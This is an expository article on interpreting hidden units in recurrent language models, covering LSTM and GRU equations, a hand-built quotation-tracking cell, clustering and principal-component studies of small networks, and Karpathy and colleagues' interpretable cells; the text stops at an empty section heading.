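# Interpreting individual units in LSTMs and other recurrent language models

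## Recurrent language models and their hidden units

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. A recurrent language model does this with a neural network that reads the text one piece at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Recurrent networks are an old idea in cognitive science, and one variety, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), was among the strongest tools for language in the mid-2010s. The transformer, introduced in 2017, has since replaced it.

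Each number in the hidden state is a unit. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and what a given unit records is a by-product that no one specifies. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups nonetheless found units whose values tracked something a human reader could name, such as whether the text was inside quotation marks, how far along a line it was, whether a review was favourable, or whether the subject of a sentence was singular. Such findings are easy to get wrong, and judging them takes some knowledge of what a unit is and how its value changes.

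### Predicting the next symbol

A text is a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ of symbols, which may be characters or words. At each step $t$ the model produces a distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ over its vocabulary, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the symbols that occur. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of $-\log p$ for the symbols that actually came next. The targets come from the text itself, so nobody needs to mark where a quotation begins or which noun is the subject.

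What researchers can hope to find in a recurrent language model depends partly on whether it predicts characters or words. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained models on single characters, with a vocabulary of 87 for Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and 101 for the source code of the Linux kernel. Such a model has to learn spelling, punctuation and layout from scratch. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a model that predicts whole words from a vocabulary of 50,000, where the interesting regularities are grammatical.

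Learning to predict the next item in a sequence can require a recurrent network to retain information about earlier items. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict a stream of letters one at a time. The consonants b, d and g came in random order, but one a always followed b, two i's followed d, and three u's followed g. After training, the error was high on the consonants, which were unpredictable, and low on the vowels. When the current letter is u, that letter alone does not determine whether another u or a new consonant comes next, so the network must have retained some information about how many u's had come before.

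### The simple recurrent network

Elman's design keeps that trace in the plainest way available. After each step the network copies the values of its hidden units into a second set of units, and at the next step the hidden units receive those copies along with the new input. In the notation now usual,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector that stands for the current symbol, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $b$ is a vector of constants, the biases. The function tanh squashes each unit's total into the range from −1 to 1 (Elman's own units ran from 0 to 1). $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step, so whatever the network retains about this particular text sits in $h$. The prediction comes from a second set of weights, with one row $v_k$ for each symbol $k$ in the vocabulary:

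$$p(x_{t+1}=k \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{\exp(v_k \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(v_{k'} \cdot h_t)}$$

A unit can therefore affect the output directly, through its weights in the rows $v_k$, and indirectly, by influencing later hidden states through $U$. Many networks stack several such layers. The second layer takes the first layer's $h_t$ as input, and only the top layer feeds the prediction.

Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning long-range connections, such as the link between an opening quotation mark and the closing one two hundred characters later. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains why. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the activation function. For the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, that slope never exceeds 0.25. If every weight along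 a path is smaller than 4 in absolute value, every factor is below 1 and the signal shrinks exponentially. With a weight of 2, the factor is at most 0.5, and less than a millionth of the signal remains after twenty steps. If the factors exceed 1, the signal blows up and the weights may oscillate.

### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedy was a memory cell whose value carries over to the next step with a weight of exactly 1, so the error signal passes back through it unchanged. They argued that this cell alone would create a conflict, because the same incoming weight would have to store some inputs and keep out others, and the same outgoing weight would have to deliver the stored value at some steps and withhold it at others. They therefore added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step and multiplies by what flows into and out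 of the cell.

The original design had an input gate and an output gate only. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, pointed out that on an unbroken stream of input the cell's value may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down, and they added a forget gate with which a cell can reset itself. With that addition the equations are

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
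$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

and the hidden state follows from the cell state:
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each cell has its own three gates and its own candidate value. The candidate $g$ is the new value available to the cell at this step, and the input gate $i$ sets how much of it the cell takes in. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value stays. Despite its name, the cell keeps the whole old value when $f$ is 1 and loses it when $f$ is 0. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's value appears in the hidden state $h$. The next layer, the prediction and the gates at the following step depend on the cell only through $h$, so a cell whose output gate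 is 0 can hold a value without passing it to the rest of the network.

An LSTM thus has two vectors that a researcher might inspect, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, so a report of a unit's "activation" is incomplete unless it specifies which one was measured. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that the tanh in the last line gives the output the same range as an ordinary tanh unit. The cell state $c$ has no such bound.

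Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the final tanh were its most critical parts. Their standard version also has "peephole" connections, through which the gates receive the cell state directly. The equations above leave these out, as Karpathy and colleagues do, so interpreting the gates in a particular model requires knowing which version it uses.

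The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, did away with the separate cell state and used two gates, both of which the network computes as an LSTM computes its own:

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

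The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h$, and the update gate $z$ sets the blend of old state and candidate. Because $z$ controls both how much is kept and how much is added, a unit that takes in nine tenths of the candidate keeps one tenth of the old state. The equations follow Karpathy and colleagues, so a high $z$ means the unit mostly replaces its old state. In Cho and colleagues' version, $z$ multiplies the old state, so a high $z$ means the unit mostly keeps it.

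### A cell built by hand to track quotation marks

Karpathy and colleagues call it "a simple exercise" to write down weights for a cell that records whether the text is inside a quotation, and they then found such a cell in a trained model. The exercise is instructive because a straight quotation mark is the same character at both ends of a quotation, so the cell must respond to it in opposite ways at the start and the end.

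Let $q$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let $h$ be the cell's own output at the previous step. Set

$$i = \sigma(-10 + 20q - 30h), \qquad f = \sigma(10 - 20q), \qquad g \approx 1, \qquad o \approx 1$$

A large positive bias is enough to hold the candidate and the output gate near 1. Since $\sigma(10)$ is 0.99995 and $\sigma(-10)$ is 0.00005, each of the other two gates is in practice either open or shut. The cell starts at 0 and receives the string `a "hi" b`:

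| Character | q | h before | Input gate | Forget gate | c after | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (space) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| " | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| h | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| i | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| " | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (space) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the opening mark, the input gate is $\sigma(-10 + 20 - 0) = \sigma(10)$, close to 1, and the forget gate is close to 0. The cell drops its old value of 0 and takes in the candidate, so $c = 1$ and $h = \tanh(1) = 0.76$. On the letters "h" and "i", the forget gate is open and the input gate is closed, so the cell keeps its value. At the closing mark, the forget gate erases the cell again, but the term $-30h$ now contributes −22.8. The input gate is therefore $\sigma(-12.8)$, close to 0, and the cell returns to about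 0.

The cell follows an exclusive-or rule. It ends a step "on" if it was already on or the character is a quotation mark, but not if both hold. No single weighted sum with a threshold can compute that function, so a lone tanh unit that receives only the current character and its own last value cannot be this switch. Two tanh units can do this together if one is on only at the opening mark and the other is on at every later character until the closing mark. Neither unit alone then shows whether the text is inside a quotation, but their sum does.

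Strictly, the cell records whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd, which in tidy text is the same as being inside a quotation. The forget gate leaks a little, so after a thousand characters inside a quotation $c$ has fallen to about 0.96. After some 23,000 characters $h$ falls below one third, $10 - 30h$ turns positive, and the closing mark would switch the cell on again. Ordinary text causes errors much sooner. A stray mark, such as an inch sign, inverts the reading from there on. In novels where a speech runs over several paragraphs, each paragraph opens with a new mark although the last one never closed, so the cell switches off in mid-speech.

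These weights are not the only solution. The forget gate could instead stay at 1, with the input gate opening at every quotation mark and the candidate equal to +1 when $h$ is near 0 and −1 when it is near 0.76. The cell again goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Plots of the two cells' values on the string above would look alike even though their gates behave differently, which is a reason to look at the gates as well as the value.

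### Local codes, distributed codes and features

In the hand-built cell, one unit performs the whole task. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation, which uses one computing element for each thing the network represents. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many things. They also warn that people who set connections by hand can easily feel they understand the network, and that this feeling can be illusory when the computation depends on a whole pattern of interacting units. Lakretz and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, calling a code local, sparse or distributed according to the fraction of units that carry the information.

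"Distributed" covers two different arrangements, however. Olah's (2023) informal note *Distributed Representations* distinguishes them using an example with four colours, four shapes, and units that are either on or off. A fully local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and each object turns on two of them. This code is distributed, since no unit stands for "red square", yet every unit has a plain meaning. A third code, also distributed, numbers the sixteen objects and writes the number in binary on four units. It uses the fewest units, but none of them has a meaning that a person would recognise.

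Researchers on transformers mostly use the word feature for a property of the input that the model represents, like the colours and shapes here. They usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If $d$ is a vector of length 1, the strength of the feature is $d \cdot h$, a weighted sum over all the units. A single unit is the special case in which $d$ has one entry equal to 1 and the rest 0. *Relational Composition* (2024) raises a difficulty for this definition. Some vectors inside a model may act only as reference tags that bind pieces of information together, and these would have no interpretation in terms of the input.

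Superposition means storing more features than there are units. Two units can hold three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second feature is present, its own direction gives a reading of 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a threshold at zero picks out the right one. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are present at once. A researcher who watched only the first unit would see it at 1 for the first feature and at −0.5 for the other two, and could easily take it for a noisy detector of the first feature.

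A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of learned directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_j s_j d_j$$

It usually has many more directions than there are units. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the size of the coefficients $s_j$, so only a few coefficients are nonzero on any one input. If it works on the two-unit example, it returns the three directions. We would still need to show what each direction stands for, as we would for a unit.

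### Ablation, clamping and what a claim about a unit requires

Researchers in this area often use two interventions, ablation and clamping. Ablating a unit means fixing it at zero or another constant while the model runs and measuring what changes. Lakretz and colleagues did this to each of the 1,300 units of their LSTM, one at a time. Zero is not necessarily neutral. The quote cell above is at zero outside quotations, so fixing it at zero gives the rest of the network a false value whenever the text is inside one. Using the cell's average is no better, because in a text that is one quarter dialogue the average is about 0.19, a value the working cell never takes. Clamping a unit means holding it at a chosen value while the model generates text. If the model relies on the quote cell, holding it at 0.76 throughout should make the output read like the inside of a quotation.

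A claim that a unit means "inside a quotation" has to meet three conditions. First, the unit's value must differ reliably between quoted and unquoted text on passages that were not used to select the unit, including difficult ones such as speech that runs over several paragraphs. Second, the unit must respond to little else. Quoted speech in a novel tends to have shorter sentences and more first-person pronouns, so a unit that tracked either of these would look like a quote detector until someone tested it on quoted official prose or unquoted first-person narration. Third, the model has to use the unit. Ablating or clamping it should change the predictions that depend on the property, especially the probability of a closing quotation mark, and should leave most others unchanged.

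A unit can satisfy some of these conditions and fail the others. If the hand-built cell has no outgoing weights except the one to its own input gate, it still tracks quotations perfectly, but no prediction depends on it. Olah gives a related case for diagnostic classifiers, or probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe will easily find "red" in the sixteen-unit code for coloured shapes, although red is not one of the code's features.

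Ablation results can also be misleading about whether a network uses a unit. A large effect may reflect general damage, because ablation puts the network in a state it was not trained to handle, so a fair test compares the effect with that of ablating other units. A missing effect does not show that the unit is unused. Lakretz and colleagues found that they could ablate any one unit without hurting their model's choice of verb form on easy sentences, and they traced this to other units that carried the same grammatical information in a more distributed way.

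## Reading the whole hidden state of a small network

The first researchers to look inside recurrent networks trained on language studied the whole hidden state as one vector instead of looking for meaningful units. They were connectionists, cognitive scientists who model the mind as a network of simple units, and around 1990 they were training networks on small artificial languages. These networks had at most 150 hidden units, so the researchers could save the entire hidden state after every word. Their two main methods, cluster analysis and principal component analysis, are still a common first step with any set of activations, but both can convincingly suggest that a network does something it does not.

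### Recording, averaging and clustering

In the paper that introduced the letter task, Elman also trained a network to predict words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a lexicon of 29 nouns and verbs. Each word was a vector with a single 1, at a position unrelated to the word's meaning or grammar. The network had 150 hidden units and read the stream of about 27,500 words six times, with no breaks between sentences. Since several words can usually come next, Elman compared the outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words in the corpus. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean the proportions matched exactly.

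He then froze the weights, ran the corpus through the network again and saved the 150 hidden values after every word. For each of the 29 words, he averaged all its vectors. Finally, he applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar vectors first, then joins the resulting groups until all the words are in one tree.

The main split in the tree was between verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they require, allow or exclude a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. No one had given the network these categories. They were implicit in which words occur next to each other.

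Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in a fresh set of 10,000 sentences. Without further training, "zog" appeared where "man" had been in the tree. He compared this to a learner's intelligent guess about an unfamiliar word. A simpler reading is that the word's place in the tree came mostly from the words before it, because the input unit for "zog" had been at 0 throughout training, leaving its weights at their random starting values.

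The averaging step has a weakness, which Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out. Nouns of one class follow the same kinds of words, so their average vectors will resemble each other even in an untrained network. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors. This produced the same tree, and no vector fell in another word's branch. In the branches for both "boy" and "girl", most sentence-initial uses grouped together, as did most sentence-final ones. Averaging cannot be the only cause of the tree, then, but the result does not show that training produced the groups, because Elman's paper has no tree from the network before training for comparison.

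### Sentences as paths through principal components

A cluster tree shows which states are alike but not the order in which a sentence passes through them, so Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, plotted sentences as paths. The new language had 23 items, including singular and plural nouns, verbs that had to agree with them, and the word "who", which allowed clauses inside clauses. The network had 70 hidden units. When Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, it failed to learn. It learned when he trained it on four sets of 10,000 sentences in turn, with five passes through each, and raised the share of sentences with relative clauses from none to 25, 50 and then 75 per cent.

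Seventy dimensions are too many to plot, so he looked for a few directions along which the hidden state varies most. If $\bar h$ is the mean of the $N$ saved vectors, their covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_n - \bar h)(h_n - \bar h)^\top$$

The eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $C$, in order of decreasing eigenvalue, are the principal components, and the state's position on component $k$ at step $t$ is

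$$z_k(t) = u_k \cdot (h_t - \bar h)$$

This is a weighted sum over all the units, like the features researchers now look for in transformers, except that the direction is chosen only by variance.

The second component tracked the number of the main subject. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The two paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb, when number no longer matters in this language. On components 1 and 3, a verb's position depended on the objects it takes. On components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced the same shape as the main clause but was shifted, and a clause nested inside it was shifted again. The pattern degraded after about three levels of nesting.

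Elman chose which components to plot after looking at the paths, and 70 components give 2,415 possible pairs of axes, so a pattern in one plot could be an accident. That is unlikely for relative clauses, because he reports that every sentence of the same grammatical form gave the same pattern. For grammatical number, he prints only two pairs of sentences as evidence.

Principal components also cannot recover features in superposition, because they are perpendicular to one another and never outnumber the units. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in two units, if each feature occurs alone and equally often, the variance is the same in every direction, so the analysis returns two arbitrary axes. A sparse autoencoder can do better on such data because it is trained to find directions that are seldom active, whatever their variance.

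### Why they read the population

Elman ignored single units because he saw advantages in representing information as patterns across many units. With a local code, where each unit stands for one thing, the designer must decide in advance how many units to provide for subjects, agents and so on, and sentences can always contain one more. A pattern over a fixed set of units has no such hard limit. He also argued that patterns can represent both a word and its context, since all uses of "boy" lie close together while each use keeps a trace of its context. On this view, the activation of one unit may mean nothing in isolation, and the directions of interest may not line up with the units.

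Elman also used the results to respond to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that connectionist networks cannot represent structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. He took the paths as evidence that a distributed code can hold such structure, and he suggested thinking of words as cues that move the network from state to state.

The plots support the claim that a distributed code can be analysed, but they do not show that the code was distributed. Elman did not compare his components with the best single units or report how evenly the 70 units contribute to the second component. If nearly all of that component's weight fell on one unit, the plot would look the same. His smallest network is a counterexample to any general rule that hidden units cannot be interpreted individually. It had two hidden units and learned to predict a stream of bits in which every third bit was the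 exclusive-or of the two before it. One unit became active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated.

### Clusters against a known grammar

Natural language has no agreed list of internal states to compare a network with, but an artificial grammar can supply one. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) used the psychologist Arthur Reber's finite-state grammar, which consists of a few numbered nodes joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from the first node to the last spells a string such as TXS or PTVV. Each letter labels two different arrows, so the current letter does not determine which letters may come next, and predicting them well requires keeping track of the node.

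A network with three hidden units learned from 60,000 random strings to predict which letters a grammar permits next. A letter counted as permitted if its output exceeded 0.3. By that test, the network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings and, out of 130,000 random strings, only the 260 that were grammatical. Clustering the hidden vectors produced groups that matched the nodes of the grammar. Within each group, the vectors split again by the route the string had taken to the node, although the route doesn't affect which letters can come next.

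A network with 15 hidden units reached the same standard of performance after only 20,000 strings, but its clusters were quite different. Only two nodes had a single cluster each, while the others had several, one for each letter that leads to the node. The paper describes the neat match in the smaller network as the exception. Two networks can therefore perform equally well but yield different cluster trees, and an analyst who counted clusters in the larger one would conclude that it has more states than the task does.

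### Clusters before training

Clusters of hidden vectors can match a grammar's nodes even in an untrained network, so the match alone does not show what training taught the network. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) gave a network with two hidden units random weights and fed it every string of the Reber grammar up to eight letters long. The hidden vectors fell into groups according to the last two letters, which determine the node in this grammar. Kolen concluded that the most cited "discovery" of recurrent network training was independent of training.

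The reason lies in the update rule. Suppose that two different strings end in the same symbol, and let $h$ and $h'$ be their hidden states. Then

$$\|h_t - h'_t\| \le s\,\|U\|\,\|h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1}\|$$

where $s$ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for tanh, 0.25 for the logistic function) and $\|U\|$ is the most that the recurrent weights can stretch a vector. If $s\|U\|$ is 0.5, three shared symbols shrink any earlier difference to an eighth or less. Networks usually start with small weights, so states that share a recent past begin close together.

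Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that when the initial weights are small, these early clusters correspond to the contexts of a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few symbols. They also extracted working predictive models from the clusters. An untrained network is therefore a demanding baseline, and any claim about what training added should start by comparing the trained network with it.

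Kolen's result weakens Elman's noun and verb tree more than his agreement study. Much of the tree could result from recent words. In the agreement sentences, the last three words before the main verb are identical, so an untrained network with small weights would have brought the two states close together by then. The paths in Elman's network stayed apart until the verb, which is much harder to explain without learning.

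### Choosing where to divide the states

Several groups went further than clustering and extracted a finite-state machine from a trained network. They divided the space of hidden states into regions, treated each region as one state, and recorded which region followed which on each input. Kolen (1994), in *Fool's Gold*, objected that these regions need not be states in the sense used in automata theory. There, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input, and two hidden states can be close together without meeting this condition.

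He built a network with three hidden units whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit, and started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Smaller regions would only delay this spread. An extracted machine will seem to jump at random between states, although the network is deterministic.

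His other example uses a dot circling at constant speed instead of a network. At regular intervals, an observer writes r or l depending on whether the dot is right or left of a line. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Sequences from many dots at different speeds form a language in which the second run must match the first to within one symbol, and no finite-state machine can check that for runs of any length. The language is context-free, the next class up. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language becomes context-sensitive, which is one class higher again. The dots move the same way in both cases, so the difference in complexity comes from how they are observed.

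This argument is a reason to test an extracted machine before trusting it, but such a machine can still be accurate. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, tested networks on strings much longer than those in training and found that, with enough training, a network can become a true finite-state automaton. Das and Mozer (1994), in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, made clustering part of training, so that the network developed discrete states as it learned. For a long time, no one thoroughly tested the general assumption behind extraction on modern recurrent networks. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, set out to do so, using languages whose correct automaton is known.

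### What a cluster plot leaves out about use

Even a stable, trained cluster may not affect the predictions. The probabilities depend on the hidden state only through the products $v_k \cdot h$. If the difference between two states adds the same amount to every product, the two states give identical predictions, however far apart they are in the tree. The difference can then affect predictions only through later states. The routes that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found inside each node are of this kind, since the grammar does not require them.

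Small differences between hidden states can, however, determine a prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also used a grammar in which the first letter, T or P, returns as the last letter after a stretch that follows the same rules in both cases. When the two versions of the stretch had equal statistics, a network with 15 hidden units predicted the last letter correctly 75 per cent of the time after 900,000 training strings. When the two versions had slightly different letter frequencies during training, the network reached 100 per cent, even on test strings without that difference. In the cluster tree, states at the same point in the stretch grouped together whatever the first letter had been. The first letter caused only small variations within these groups, which the paper calls shading. The final prediction depended on this shading, so an analyst who looked only at the large groups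 would have missed how the network remembered the first letter.

To find out whether a network uses a direction, we have to change the state along it. For Elman's second component, this would mean stopping after "boy who boys chase", moving $h$ along $u_2$ until $z_2$ has the value it takes in the plural sentence, and checking whether the network now gives "chase" a higher probability than "chases". Elman did not report such a test. The paths converge just when number stops mattering, which suggests that the network uses the component, but it could instead be using another direction that varies along with it. Ablating a unit also changes the state along one direction, the unit's own axis.

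## Finding cells that track quotes and brackets by inspection

Elman plotted the combined state of a whole layer, whereas Karpathy and colleagues looked at individual cells in LSTMs that predicted the characters of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code. They printed a passage of text, coloured each character by the value of one cell, and looked for cells whose colours followed some feature of the text. This method needs no labels and no second model.

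### Colouring a text by one cell

The analyst runs the trained model on a passage and saves the cell state $c$ of every layer after each character, much as Elman did. For each cell, the analyst then prints the passage with every character shaded by that cell's $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1, and names the cells that follow a pattern. The best LSTM on *War and Peace* had three layers and about 1.3 million parameters, which works out to roughly 700 cells, so the analyst has to read about 700 shaded copies of the same passage.

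For the hand-built quote cell, the string `a "hi" b` would be blue from the opening quotation mark to the "i" and colourless elsewhere. The closing mark has no colour because each character's shading shows the cell's value after the network has read it.

The colour doesn't reflect the output gate, so a cell can be bright blue at a step where it passes nothing to the rest of the network. The tanh also flattens large values, so a cell at 3 and a cell at 10 both appear solid blue, although the one at 10 can lose much more of its value before its output changes noticeably. Plotting the raw $c$ and the output gate next to the coloured text solves both problems.

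Among 700 cells, one may match the two or three quotations in a short passage by chance, so the analyst should also print the chosen cell's activations on new passages.

### The cells in the 2015 networks

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with one, two and three layers, in up to four sizes from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. Two layers usually did better than one, while adding a third gave mixed results. The table gives the lowest test loss for each type of network, measured as the average $-\log p$ per character. They reported no results for plain networks at the largest size, but plain networks also generally had higher loss than LSTMs and GRUs of the same size.

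| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |
| 20-gram model | 1.195 | 0.889 |

The coloured examples come from the best LSTMs. One cell starts high on each line and falls slowly with every character until the next newline. It seems to count the characters in a line, though we can't confirm this from coloured text alone. Other cells switch on inside quotations, inside the parentheses after an "if" in the kernel code, or inside strings and comments. Another grows stronger as the code is indented more deeply.

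In one example, the quote cell stayed on throughout a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training passed error signals back through at most 100 characters, so no signal could directly link the closing mark to the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter quotations and then generalise. This is plausible because the LSTM's gate equations don't include the number of steps since the quotation began. If the forget gate stays very close to 1 on ordinary letters, weights that work over 80 characters will usually work over 230.

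### What the gates add

The paper also plots the fraction of time each gate spends left-saturated (below 0.1) or right-saturated (above 0.9) on the test text. Several forget gates were almost always right-saturated, so their cells kept most of their value from one step to the next. Karpathy and colleagues describe these cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which would make its cell ignore its own past. No output gate was consistently open or shut.

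The 0.9 cutoff is loose for a claim about long memory. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.9 loses half its value in under seven characters. A cell that keeps half its value for 230 characters without writing anything new needs a forget gate that averages about 0.997. The two cells look the same on the saturation plot.

The first layer behaved differently from the others. Its gates were seldom near 0 or 1 in any of the LSTMs, and the paper has no clear explanation for this. In the GRU, the first layer's update gates were rarely near 0 and its reset gates almost never near 1, so its units mostly replaced their old state with a candidate that drew little on the past. An analyst looking for long-range cells in a network like this should probably start above the first layer.

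### Whether the predictions show long-range memory

Karpathy and colleagues tested whether the networks used distant text by comparing them with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from smoothed counts of short strings and cannot use anything beyond the last 20 characters. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network scored 1.077 and the 20-gram model scored 1.195. If these scores use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct character was 0.34 for the network and 0.30 for the 20-gram model. The best network was a three-layer GRU, while the coloured cells come from LSTMs, but the best LSTM scored only 0.005 worse.

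The paper calls the LSTM's advantage over the 20-gram model weak evidence of memory beyond 20 characters, because the 20-gram model's smoothing method was designed for words and may not suit characters. The breakdown by character is more persuasive. The LSTM's advantage was largest on characters that depend on distant text, such as brackets and whitespace in the code, and the newline in the novel, which comes about every 70 characters. For the closing brace in the kernel code, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly declined.

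Most of the errors had little to do with long-range memory, however. The best LSTM made errors on 42 per cent of the novel's test text, counting an error whenever it gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. It made 44,000 fewer errors than an LSTM with one twenty-sixth as many parameters, and a model seeing at most the last nine characters could also have avoided 36,000 of those 44,000. The extra parameters mostly improved short-range prediction, so the cells whose function is easiest to identify may account for only a small part of the network's performance.

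Two years earlier, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013), in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, had studied closing parentheses by layer instead of by unit. One of their networks had five layers of plain tanh units, each connected directly to the output, so the score for each possible next character was a sum of five contributions. They plotted each layer's contribution to the score for ")" through a 296-character parenthesis, longer than the 250-character sequences they trained on. Unlike coloured text, such a plot directly shows contributions to the prediction, but it does not identify any unit.

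Hermans and Schrauwen also removed one layer's contribution at a time. When they removed the bottom layer's contribution, the network's generated text soon became strings of rare characters, and when they removed the top layer's, it became word-length strings of common syllables. They caution that the layers' contributions are probably not independent, so removing one may also expose a bias that another was cancelling.

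Karpathy and colleagues did not remove any cells, so their paper does not show that the networks use the quote cell to predict closing marks. The LSTM predicted these marks better than the 20-gram model did, and one of its cells tracked quotations, but other cells could explain the improvement. They also did not report how often the quote cell was wrong or how many cells had no recognisable pattern. They claim that interpretable cells exist in networks trained on real text, and their examples are enough to support this.

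### Searching for passages with the same pattern

Reading coloured text limits the analyst to the passages on the page. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool that searches a whole dataset for similar patterns. The user selects a stretch of text from position $a$ to position $b$ and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool finds the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout,

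$$S = \{\, j : h_{t,j} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

where $h$ may be the hidden state or the cell state, which they found easier to work with. The user can also require that the units be below the threshold just before or after the stretch. The tool then computes the same set for other stretches in the data, ranks them by how many units they share with the selection, and shows the top 50. Grammatical labels can appear alongside them.

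In a two-layer word model with 650 units per layer, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, most of which began with different words. Selecting a stretch that began "has invited" returned verb phrases. Strobelt and colleagues then computed the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled corpus, and the two kinds of phrase separated in a plot of principal components. They did this outside the tool because, they say, it cannot be used to confirm or deny a hypothesis. As with the earlier cluster plots, an untrained network would be a useful comparison, since noun phrases and verb phrases contain different words and might separate even without training. The threshold is one-sided, so the search misses units that mark a phrase by going strongly negative.

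Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning in models of text or biological sequences, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. Interpretable units were more common in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where a unit switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. Like chord progressions, quotes and brackets have a definite beginning and end, which most properties of language lack. This may explain why quotes became the standard example.

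### Units that mark the ends of words

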